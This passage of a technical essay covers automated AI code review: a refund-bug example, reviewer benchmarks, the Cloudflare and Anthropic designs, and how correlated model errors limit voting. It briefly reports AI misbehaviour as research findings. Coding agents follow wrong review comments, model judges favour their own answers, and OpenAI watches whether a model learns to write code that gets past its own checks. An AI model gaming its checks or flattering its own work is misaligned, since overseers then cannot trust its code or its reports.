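+     cents = sum(i.price_cents * i.quantity for i in order.items)
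+     return cents / 100
```

### One review, step by step

The reviewer first reads the ticket and the diff. The function used to return cents, and the diff divides that value by 100 so that the order page gets euros, as the ticket asks. But other code may rely on the function returning cents.

Next, the reviewer forms hypotheses about what could go wrong. A useful hypothesis names a situation and a wrong result, so that a search or a test can refute it. This diff suggests three:

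- Some other part of the shop still expects cents and will now use an amount that is 100 times too small.
- The function crashes if an order has no list of items.
- The division produces a floating-point number, which can't represent most decimal amounts exactly.

The reviewer then searches the repository. The name `order_total` turns up on the order page and in the refund code:

```python
def refund(order):
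    payments.send_refund(order.card, amount_cents=order_total(order))
```

This supports the first hypothesis. The second is wrong because the code that creates an order always gives it a list, even an empty one. To test the third, the reviewer looks at how the project handles money elsewhere. Other functions use Python's exact `Decimal` type, but the order page rounds to two decimal places, so customers would see the right total. A text search can miss code that calls a function indirectly, so finding no other callers wouldn't prove that there are none.

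To confirm the first hypothesis, the reviewer runs the refund code in a sandbox. It creates an order for €59.90 and replaces the payment provider with a stand-in that records the requested amount. The old code requests 5,990 cents and the new code requests 59.9, so the new code would refund the customer about 60 cents.

Finally, the reviewer decides what to report. It should include the refund error, with the order, both amounts and the line in the refund code, and leave out the crash, which the search ruled out. The floating-point number breaks a project convention but causes no visible error, so reporting it may not be worth the author's time.

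A model that sees only the diff can form the same three hypotheses, but it can't test them. If it reports all three, the author has to do the searching and may find the crash warning first. If it reports only what looks wrong in the diff, it may leave out the refund error, since the diff doesn't mention refunds.

A program runs these steps as a loop, and Gullstrand Heander and colleagues describe one such loop in detail. The program sends the model its instructions, the diff and a list of tools. Whenever the model calls a tool, the program runs it on the repository and adds the result to the conversation. This continues until the model gives its final answer or the program stops it. The tools can read and search the code as it was before and after the change. Review agents have no editing tools, so they can't alter the code they are reviewing. They are allowed to report only problems that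 the change introduces or exposes. The refund error would qualify, even though the refund code didn't change.

### From CriticGPT to a reviewer with tools

OpenAI's earlier reviewer, CriticGPT, could not look anything up. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained it to criticise short pieces of code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people would rate highly. Because the contractors had planted the bugs, the researchers could measure how many a critic found.

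CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors were typical of those OpenAI hired for such work, with a median of five years' Python experience, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. The researchers expected that some people could do better. Evaluators preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases where the errors were ones models had made naturally.

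The models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug. The researchers used this to control the balance. They generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest score:

score = predicted human rating + length bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which find more bugs but also make more false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

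*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI later built for Codex, its coding agent. For the evaluation, people judged review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. When it could search the repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

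Changing the prompt usually raises recall and lowers precision, or the reverse. Access to the repository can improve both, because the reviewer can search it to confirm some suspicions and refute others. OpenAI reports the combined effect of searching and running code, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. The company was also evaluating its own product, with models from 2025.

### When a finding is worth reporting

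Trębacz and colleagues chose to give up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to report the findings with the highest expected benefit:

benefit = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct). The saving is what the team gains by learning of a real problem now rather than later. The cost of checking always applies, because somebody has to check the finding whether or not it is right. The cost of a false alarm is the further damage from a wrong finding, such as a needless edit or lost trust.

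The formula can be worked through in minutes with invented figures. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of being right, takes 5 minutes to check and costs another 15 minutes if it is wrong. If it concerns a bug that would take 60 minutes to deal with later, the result is positive. If it is a style remark that saves 2 minutes, the result is negative:

- bug: 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 15 = +40
- style remark: 0.8 × 2 − 5 − 0.2 × 15 = −6.4

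The formula also gives the probability above which a finding is worth reporting:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (saving + cost of a false alarm)

For the bug, this is 20 / 75, or about 27%. For the style remark, it is 20 / 17, or more than 100%, so the reviewer should not make the remark even if it is certain to be correct. The floating-point remark in the refund example probably falls into this group.

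Running the code before reporting a finding can make the report more useful. Suppose the 60-minute bug has only a 50% chance of being real. Reporting it immediately has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 60 − 5 − 0.5 × 15 = 17.5 minutes. If running the code can show whether the bug is real, the reviewer reports it only when it is, and the author can confirm it in perhaps 2 minutes. The expected benefit is then 0.5 × (60 − 2) = 29 minutes, minus the time the run takes.

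The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Findings to which a model assigns an 80% chance of being correct may be correct only half the time, so a team needs to compare these estimates with the outcomes of past findings. The savings are also uncertain, especially for a rare but serious failure. The formula also treats each finding separately, although the tenth comment on a pull request probably gets less attention than the first.

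Trębacz and colleagues therefore let each project adjust the balance in its instructions to the reviewer, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as much as possible. The choice can make a large difference to how much developers have to read. OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. In Gullstrand Heander and colleagues' study, the review agents commented on 82% to 94% of pull requests, depending on the model. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two collections of pull requests differ and four agents reviewed each change in the second study.

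### Why training needs a different checker

OpenAI also uses automated checks while training models to write code, and there it prefers recall, accepting more false alarms to catch more bugs. In training, a model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the checker misses a bug, it can reward the model for writing that bug, whereas a false alarm lowers the score of one good attempt but takes up nobody's time.

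Under the reporting formula, if no human checks the findings and a false alarm does as much harm as losing 1 minute, the 60-minute bug is worth flagging at any probability above 1/61, or about 1.6%.

A checker used in training may also have extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions strictly. A deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete ticket and the surrounding code. If it enforces a wrong guess, it annoys people who understood the task correctly. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one checker for both training and deployment. A model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker might learn to write overly cautious or stylised code.

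Nobody seems to know how far a checker used to train a code-writing model should favour recall over precision. McAleese and colleagues considered the best balance unclear because finding it would require a separate training run for each setting, which was too expensive. Even if each false alarm did little harm on its own, false alarms that always flagged the same kind of correct code could teach the model to avoid writing it.

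### When the author changes the code

Companies often measure the share of review comments that lead the author to edit the code. OpenAI's reviewer gets edits for 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. OpenAI also reports that more than 80% of the reactions developers leave on the comments are positive. In October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day.

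The 46% does not measure precision. An author may reject a correct comment because the problem is minor, belongs in another pull request or can wait, or may follow a wrong one because a harmless edit is quicker than an argument. Coding agents often follow wrong comments too, as Wynter's experiment with comments from GitHub Copilot's reviewer showed. OpenAI says that its code authors often use Codex to address comments, so some of the edits may reflect the agent's tendency to comply.

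The lower figure for Codex's own code is therefore hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on that code, or the people responsible for it may take less interest in the comments. The figure also doesn't show whether the reviewer missed defects in the 64% of Codex pull requests it didn't comment on.

Asking developers whether a finding is correct gives a more direct estimate of precision. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite two such estimates for company systems. ByteDance's reviewer had a reported precision of 75%. At Ericsson, developers rated 96% of 206 findings as correct, but only 69% of the correct ones as important enough to fix. That means they considered about two thirds of all findings both correct and worth fixing, so high precision doesn't guarantee a useful reviewer.

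The Codex reviewer and the Codex coding agent are the same model given different tasks, so they might share blind spots. OpenAI watches for this by comparing Codex's code with human code on how often the reviewer finds problems that authors act on. It considers the rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer hasn't weakened. But the comparison can't detect a defect that both the agent and the reviewer overlook, because the reviewer doesn't comment on it.

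This arrangement is common in public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. At least one AI reviewer had examined 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some changes reviewed by both. These counts are minimums because the researchers could only count agents that leave a recognisable signature.

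Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left 58% to 65% more review comments on average when the same product had written the change, and Codex left about the same number. Most of the difference came from a small group of pull requests with very many comments, and those pull requests may have been larger. The study didn't check whether the comments were correct or important. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also point out that two products can use the same model, so a reviewer from another vendor may miss the same defects.

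The type of comment varied with the author too. CodeRabbit labelled 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions to restructure code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. The agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so this difference is weak evidence of which one writes better code. Still, a team that changes its coding agent may see a different mix of comments, even if it keeps the same reviewer.

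### When the reviewer agrees with a human

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents c-CRAB, a benchmark that turns human review comments into tests. It uses problems that human reviewers have already found, so it doesn't have to rely on authors' reactions.

The researchers started with 1,313 human review comments from open-source projects. A language model removed questions, praise and anything else that no test could check. For each remaining comment, a model wrote a test that failed on the original pull request and passed once the developers had dealt with the comment. The researchers also gave each comment to a coding agent and kept only those that led the agent to a fix that passed the test. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

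To score a reviewer, they have it comment on each pull request without seeing the human comments. The same coding agent then revises the code according to the reviewer's comments, and the tests run on the result. The benchmark divides its tests into two types. Behavioural tests run the code and check what it does, while structural tests examine the source text or the available functions. These were the results:

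| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Behavioural tests passed | Structural tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

For 41.5% of the tests, at least one of the four tools led to a pass. The human comments scored 100% because the researchers had discarded every comment that didn't lead to a passing fix, so that figure doesn't measure how good human reviewers are.

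The ranking depends mostly on the structural tests, which make up 82% of the benchmark. On the 42 behavioural tests, three tools tied with 16 passes each, and Devin had 13. A structural test can also reject a valid finding. In one pull request, a human reviewer objected to a database field limited to 200 characters and asked for a field type without a limit. Claude Code found the same defect but suggested raising the limit or documenting it. Those solutions were worse than the human's, and the test failed because it checked for the unlimited field type.

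The number of comments also matters. Claude Code's 1,336 comments led to about 75 passes, and Codex's 324 comments led to about 47. Claude Code therefore found more of the problems that humans had found, but it made about 18 comments per pass, compared with about 7 for Codex. More comments also give the coding agent more reasons to edit the code, and some of those edits might pass a test by luck.

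None of this measures precision, because a comment that matches no human comment may still be right. The researchers examined 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% useful, meaning they identified a valid problem or suggested an improvement. Six pull requests are too few for a firm estimate, and a comment can be useful by this definition without being worth the interruption.

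Human comments are also an incomplete list of defects. Suppose a change has 10 defects and a human noticed 3. A tool that finds 6 of the 10, including only 1 of the human's 3, has a true recall of 60% but would score 33% on a benchmark of this kind. Such a benchmark can also overstate recall if a tool finds the same easy defects as the human and misses the rest.

Despite these limits, the results show that the tools did best on problems of correctness and robustness, such as unusual inputs, and worst on documentation and design. On maintainability, they passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the tests. Zhang and colleagues think the tools lack knowledge of each project's conventions. In one case, a maintainer had asked for a different way of detecting Google's Colab service, only because the rest of the project did it that way. A reviewer could learn this by searching the repository, but it might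 not run that search, so a written rule is more reliable.

*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates reviews without using human comments. A language model writes its own version of a change that a project has already merged, and the differences between the two versions become a checklist of what a reviewer should notice in the model's version. Another model judges whether a review covers each item. The benchmark has 2,500 pull requests in five programming languages, and in 250 of them the right response is no comment.

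GPT-4.1 scored highest among the models without special training, at 34.2 out of 100. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on similar data scored 41.1. The study's reported gain of about 40% is relative to GPT-4o's score of 29.4 before that training, and the gain over GPT-4.1 is about 20%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and each pull request changes only one file, so the scores are weak evidence of how current reviewers handle a large repository.

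The scoring also gives little weight to false alarms:

score = 0.9 × checklist coverage + 0.1 × share of clean changes left without comment

A reviewer that complained about every clean change would lose at most 10 points. Similarly, when the researchers trained a smaller model without a length penalty, its reviews became excessively wordy, but its score fell only from 25.7 to 25.4. A team that used this score to choose a reviewer might get one whose reviews nobody wants to read. The checklist can also contain doubtful items, because two versions of a change may differ without either being wrong.

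A team can run a more relevant test on its own history by taking changes that later caused a failure, restoring the repository to its state before each merge, and checking whether the reviewer finds the known defect. Including changes that have caused no trouble gives a rough idea of how often the reviewer raises false alarms. The sample would still favour defects that somebody eventually noticed. For public projects, the later fix may also be in the model's training data.

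### How much effort a review needs

Finding a fault in a change can take less work than writing the change, because the reviewer needs to find only one convincing failure. Trębacz and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the reviewer's token budget. They took problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then ran GPT-5.1-Codex with different budgets.

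The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens the coding agent used. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate. But recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on human code as the budget shrank, so a team that saves tokens on reviews of agent-written code may miss more than tests on human code would suggest. The test included only problems that an earlier reviewer had found, so it can't show whether a larger budget would reveal new ones.

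Gullstrand Heander and colleagues studied what determines how many tokens an automated review uses. They ran four review agents and one repair agent on 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 projects, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 in turn. They publicly registered their hypothesis and analysis plan before any run was complete, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. In a typical run, the review agents used about 85% of the tokens and the repair agent used the rest.

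Token use depended most on the size of the change. According to the study's estimates, doubling the number of changed lines is associated with 25% to 51% more tokens, depending on the model. Token use grows more slowly than size, probably because the reviewer has to read some surrounding code even for a small change. Splitting a large pull request in two would therefore increase the total number of tokens used, though it might still be worthwhile if people have to read the result.

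The researchers mainly wanted to know whether poor code takes more tokens to review. They measured code quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that is lower for code with features such as long functions and deeply nested conditions. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that produces the score. For changes of equal size, each additional point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. The difference between a typical change in unhealthy code and one in healthy code was 22% to 35%, or about 91,000 to 360,000 tokens per pull request.

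Much of this seems to come from file length. The typical file had 2,146 lines in the unhealthy group and 128 in the healthy one, and the agents could read at most 500 lines at a time. With file length taken into account, the CodeHealth score no longer had a clear effect. Splitting up long files will therefore probably reduce the cost of reviews more than raising the score without shortening the files.

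The agents took more steps and used more tokens in unhealthy code but wrote about as many comments as in healthy code, so each comment took more tokens. The researchers didn't check whether the comments were correct, so the study doesn't show how many tokens a correct finding takes.

Some sessions used far more tokens than normal. With Qwen3.6, the program had to stop at least one review agent in 103 pull requests, nearly always because the agent was stuck in a loop. An early version of the tools also returned 11.3 million characters from a single request, because some projects contain generated files with very long lines. One affected session read 1.8 million tokens, at least a hundred times the usual amount, yet it finished normally and nothing in its record marked it as unusual. The researchers fixed the tools and repeated the affected runs. A team that pays for each token should limit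 how much text a tool can return and how long a review can run. If a review reaches the limit, the merge gate should treat it as incomplete, since it may have no findings only because it stopped before reaching the faulty code.

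## How should the judgments of several reviewers be combined?

Suppose three automated reviewers examine the change that made the shop's order totals return euros instead of cents. One reports that refunds will now be 100 times too small, and the other two report nothing. The review stage needs a rule for combining these results.

The simplest rule is to report everything any reviewer finds. The author then learns of the refund error but also gets all three reviewers' false alarms. A majority rule reports only what at least two of the three found, so here it discards the refund error. A coordinator, usually another language model, can read all the findings and decide which to keep. A second agent can also try to refute each finding, in this case by running the refund code and checking the amount. A deterministic check, such as a test or a compiler, can be allowed to block a change, so that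 a failing refund test prevents the merge however many reviewers approved it.

| Rule | Error it reduces | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything anyone finds | Missed defects | The reviewers' false alarms add up |
| Report what a majority finds | False alarms | Defects that only one reviewer noticed |
| Let a coordinator judge | False alarms and duplicates | True findings that the coordinator misjudges |
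| Let a second agent try to refute | False alarms | True findings that are hard to demonstrate |
| Let a deterministic check veto | Missed defects of the kind it covers | Blocked merges when the check itself is wrong |

A veto can also remove a finding. If a reviewer claims that the code doesn't compile but the compiler accepts it, the stage can drop the claim. Pasting a tool's raw output into the reviewer's prompt works much worse. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested reviewers on 1,000 pull requests, half of which had needed no substantive corrections. The models raised an average of 1.9 false alarms per pull request with a simple prompt, and 6.2 when the prompt also contained static-analysis reports.

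### The arithmetic for three reviewers

Suppose each reviewer catches 50% of defects and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean changes. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a miss by one reviewer doesn't make a miss by another any more likely. Reporting everything then gives:

- recall = 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%
- false alarms = 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of clean changes

A majority rule gives:

- recall = 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 50%
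- false alarms = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of clean changes

The majority catches no more defects than a single reviewer would and costs three times as much, so its only benefit is fewer false alarms. With better reviewers, it would also catch more defects than one reviewer alone. A majority would catch 78% of defects if each reviewer caught 70%, but only 10% if each caught 20%. Nearly all the reviewers in *SWR-Bench* found less than 30% of the problems that had led developers to change the code, so voting on their findings would probably lose many real defects.

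A refuter can do better than a vote. Suppose the stage passes everything the three reviewers find to a refuter that dismisses 80% of the false findings but also 10% of the true ones. Recall is then 87.5% × 0.9 = 78.8%, and false alarms fall to 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of clean changes. These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. A refuter that dismissed 40% of the true findings would reduce recall to 52.5%.

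Now suppose 30% of defects are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because none of them reads the refund code. Each reviewer still catches 50% overall, so it must catch 0.5 / 0.7 = 71.4% of the visible ones. Reporting everything now gives:

- recall = 0.7 × (1 − 0.286³) = 68.4%

Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could never raise this above 70%.

| Rule | Recall, independent errors | Recall, 30% invisible to all | False alarms on clean changes, if independent |
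|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Anyone's findings | 87.5% | 68.4% | 27.1% |
| Anyone's findings, then the refuter | 78.8% | 61.5% | 5.9% |
| Majority | 50% | 56.1% | 2.8% |

The majority's recall rises slightly because the reviewers now agree more often on the defects they can see. But reviewers can also share false alarms. If 5% of clean changes look wrong to all three reviewers, and each reviewer still raises false alarms on 10% of clean changes overall, the majority's false-alarm rate doubles to 5.8%.

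A shared blind spot does the most harm when no reviewer reports anything. Suppose one change in five contains a defect. After one reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a defect is still 12%. After three independent reviewers find nothing, it is 4%. If the three share the blind spot, it is 10%. A team that assumes independence would think the two extra reviewers had removed two thirds of the remaining risk, when they had removed about a fifth.

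The arithmetic treats each review as a yes or no on the whole change. In practice, majority voting also requires a way to tell whether two differently worded findings describe the same problem. The launch version of Bugbot, a reviewer from the AI code editor company Cursor, ran eight passes over the same diff, each with the parts in a different order, and grouped similar findings. It dropped any finding that came up in only one pass, and a validator model checked the rest. Cursor calls this majority voting, but a finding needed to come up in only two of the eight passes. If eight independent passes each caught half the defects, a threshold of two would keep 96% of them, and a true majority of five would keep 36%. Passes by one model aren't independent, so the real figures would differ, but a low threshold is sensible when each pass misses many defects.

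### Cloudflare's specialists and coordinator

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, at first reviewed code changes by giving a single model the diff and a broad prompt. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the model made vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and advised adding error handling to functions that already had it. The company replaced this setup with up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinator.

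A program first sorts each pull request by risk. A change of up to 10 lines usually gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets a few specialists. Larger changes get all the specialists, and so does any change to a file whose path suggests it concerns security. The program also removes files that would distract the reviewers, such as generated code, but keeps database migrations even if a tool generated them. It removes the lock files that record exact package versions, so a team that copies this filter needs a dependency scanner to check those versions.

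The specialists cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's internal engineering rules, and the instruction file that coding agents read. Each works in its own session and can search the repository. Its prompt lists what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, must ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts. Every finding is labelled as a critical issue, a warning or a suggestion.

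The coordinator then removes duplicates, moves findings to the right category, and drops speculative or trivial ones. If it is unsure, it reads the source code. What remains determines the verdict:

| Findings left | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Only suggestions, or some warnings without a risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
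| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Block the merge |

A person can override the verdict by commenting "break glass", for instance to release an urgent fix.

Voting would not work in this system because usually only one specialist looks for each type of problem. The coordinator has to judge findings that no other reviewer has confirmed, which may be why Cloudflare reserves its strongest models for that role. In April 2026, these were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The specialists used cheaper models.

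From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Reviews produced about 1.2 findings each, which Cloudflare says is deliberately low. Engineers used the override on 288 pull requests, or 0.6%.

The override figure isn't a false alarm rate, because engineers can also make a needless edit to satisfy the reviewer, or close a finding by replying that they won't fix it. Cloudflare doesn't report precision, recall or escaped defects, so its results show that the system is fast, affordable and tolerable to engineers, but not how many defects it catches. Cloudflare also says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but the counts in the post's own table give 8.6% for the code quality reviewer.

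Cloudflare says its reviewers often don't know why a system has its current design, can't confirm that every other system using a changed interface has been updated, and miss many bugs that depend on timing. All the specialists may share these weaknesses and miss the same problem, which leaves the coordinator with no finding to judge.

### Anthropic's parallel search and verification

Anthropic's Code Review also has several agents examine a pull request at the same time. Each looks for a different class of problem, according to Anthropic's documentation. A verification step then checks every candidate finding against what the code does. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity, and posts them on the relevant lines with a summary. It therefore reports a problem even if only one agent finds it, provided the finding passes verification. Unlike Cloudflare's system,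 it neither approves nor blocks a change, according to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*.

Anthropic runs Code Review on nearly all its own pull requests. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Of the pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 84% received findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. Of those with fewer than 50, 31% received findings, with an average of 0.5 issues. In one case, the review caught a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem themselves.

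By the company's own count, engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true share of incorrect findings could be higher, because engineers who ignore or believe a wrong finding may never mark it. The rise to 54% is measured in comments, so it doesn't show how many defects the system caught or missed.

A review by Anthropic's system takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25, more than 12 times Cloudflare's average. The two companies haven't published a common measure of quality, so outsiders can't tell whether the more expensive reviews are better. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes a researcher who complained that Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what each agent looks for or why the system is better than others.

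Both designs separate finding problems from judging them. In another post, about searching its repositories for bugs, Cloudflare recommends a validator that can't report its own findings. Otherwise the validator could add claims that nobody else had checked.

### Do reviewers make the same mistakes?

The best general evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where it's easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second collection with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

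More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, that reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. So replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may reduce misses but make the remaining ones more alike.

Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. Including weaker models can also make a vote less accurate than the best model, but here the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

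These questions aren't code, and a model can answer some of them correctly by luck. The closest test on code had coding agents write programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers had independently implemented the same missile-defence specification. The new version used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

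Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. A reviewer given the same ambiguous text might misread it in the same way.

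Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. So voting prevented failures caused by faults in only one program, but not those caused by faults the programs shared.

The evidence on code review itself is mixed. *SWR-Bench* found large differences even between repeated runs of one model, with only 27 of the known problems found in all five runs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten separate reviews of each pull request and merged them into one, recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. The reported scores imply that precision stayed at about 17%, so merging evidently removed enough false alarms to offset those the extra reviews added. Most of the gain came from the first five reviews, and five merged reviews from Flash scored slightly higher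 than one from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a lower cost. Merging reviews from different models also helped. These are 2025 models, and the benchmark counts a correct finding as false if it doesn't match a change the developers made.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) found that combining reviewers hardly helped. Reviewers without tools judged patches, and their judgments were combined using votes, medians, averages and several learned weightings. The combination selected in advance tied with the best single reviewer, at 73.5% accuracy. The best score of any method was one percentage point higher, which could be chance. One possible reason is that these methods combine overall judgments of a patch, so a defect that only one reviewer noticed is easily outvoted, whereas merging lists of findings can preserve it.

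Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, ran five models on 150 code changes, 100 of them with planted bugs. All five found something on 55 changes, and none found anything on 19. Four of the five missed every performance bug, and the fifth found 4.5% of them. The labels for the real changes were extracted automatically, and one of the researchers works for a company that sells automated review, so the exact share of changes on which no model found anything deserves little weight. But the performance bugs are consistent with a shared blind spot, because they depended on how much data a program handles and how often it runs, which the diffs didn't include.

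Together, the results suggest that some misses are random and others are shared across reviews. Random misses are common enough to make a few repeated reviews worthwhile, since repetition reduces them, but it doesn't remove the shared ones.

### A model reviewing its own code

The LeadDev survey found that many teams have coding agents review the code those agents wrote. The model may favour its own work, or it may repeat in its review a mistake it made while writing the code.

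The first problem is self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when judging. Not all models show this bias. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% across models on one collection of questions, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that earlier studies often confused bias with quality, since a model that writes better answers is right to prefer them. All three papers study judgments of answers in general, whereas a reviewer looking for defects in one code change has no rival answer to compare it with.

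Repeating a mistake is probably the bigger problem in code review, because it can happen without favouritism. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself. In some cases, it overrated those from its own company even more. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

OpenAI's experience is more reassuring, since it considers its Codex reviewer similarly effective so far on code written by the same underlying model. But when Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known problems, it consistently found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's. The problems in Codex's code may have been harder to find, so the gap doesn't prove that the model is worse at finding its own errors. OpenAI also monitors whether the model learns to write code that gets past its own checks.

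Experiments by Sun and colleagues on vulnerable code and by Agarwal and colleagues on formal specifications suggest that self-review is useful but incomplete, since models caught most of their own mistakes but missed a quarter or more. Neither experiment shows how much a different model would have caught.

A team should give less weight to a clean review from the model that wrote the code, and for a risky change it should also require evidence from another source. A user quoted in InfoQ's article objected that having Claude review Claude's code doesn't meet even a minimum safety standard. That objection is too strong if the alternative is no review, since a fresh session can find many mistakes.

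### Prompts, context and model families

A team that wants its reviewers to make different mistakes can vary the prompt, the context or the model. Nobody seems to have compared all three on the same set of code changes, so any ranking of them is a judgment call.

Giving reviewers different prompts is the easiest option. It helps when a reviewer missed a defect because it was concentrating on something else, which is the reason for using specialists, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. A different prompt may also just make the reviewer stricter or more lenient, as Jin and Chen's prompts did. If a reviewer suspects the same defects under two prompts and only the number it reports changes, the second prompt adds little.

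Giving reviewers different context can reveal defects that no prompt or model could find without it. In the refund example, three different models that saw only the diff could at most suspect that other code still expected cents, while one reviewer that opened the refund code could confirm it. Strategize Your Career's *AI Wrote More Code. Who Reviews It?*, an account by a software engineer who runs several review agents, adds that the first files an agent opens shape how it understands a change. An agent that starts with a database migration may focus on compatibility, while one that starts with the code that receives web requests may focus on checking input. A team can vary the context by giving one reviewer only the ticket and the code, and another the records of how the program behaves in production.

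Shared context can also make reviewers' errors more alike. Cloudflare's specialist reviewers all read one file of pull request details, which saves money, but a misleading description in that file could mislead all of them. Reviewers should also finish before they see one another's conclusions. A tool tested in *SWR-Bench* had two agents discuss a change before reporting, and it scored lower on average than a single model with a simple prompt.

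Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, among programs that failed at all, 65% of pairs written by the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs written by different systems. Two review products may also use the same model under different names, as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb pointed out.

For most teams, it therefore makes sense to vary the context first, then add a second model family for risky changes. Deterministic checks and people also help because their errors have different causes. A compiler's checks don't depend on interpreting the ticket, and the requester knows what "their own" meant.

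A team can measure how independent its reviewers are by running them on old changes with known defects. If three reviewers each find half of 40 defects and their misses are independent, all three should miss about 40 × 0.5³ = 5 of the same defects. If all three miss the same 13, they share a blind spot, and reading those 13 defects may show what information they lacked.

### What a person should see

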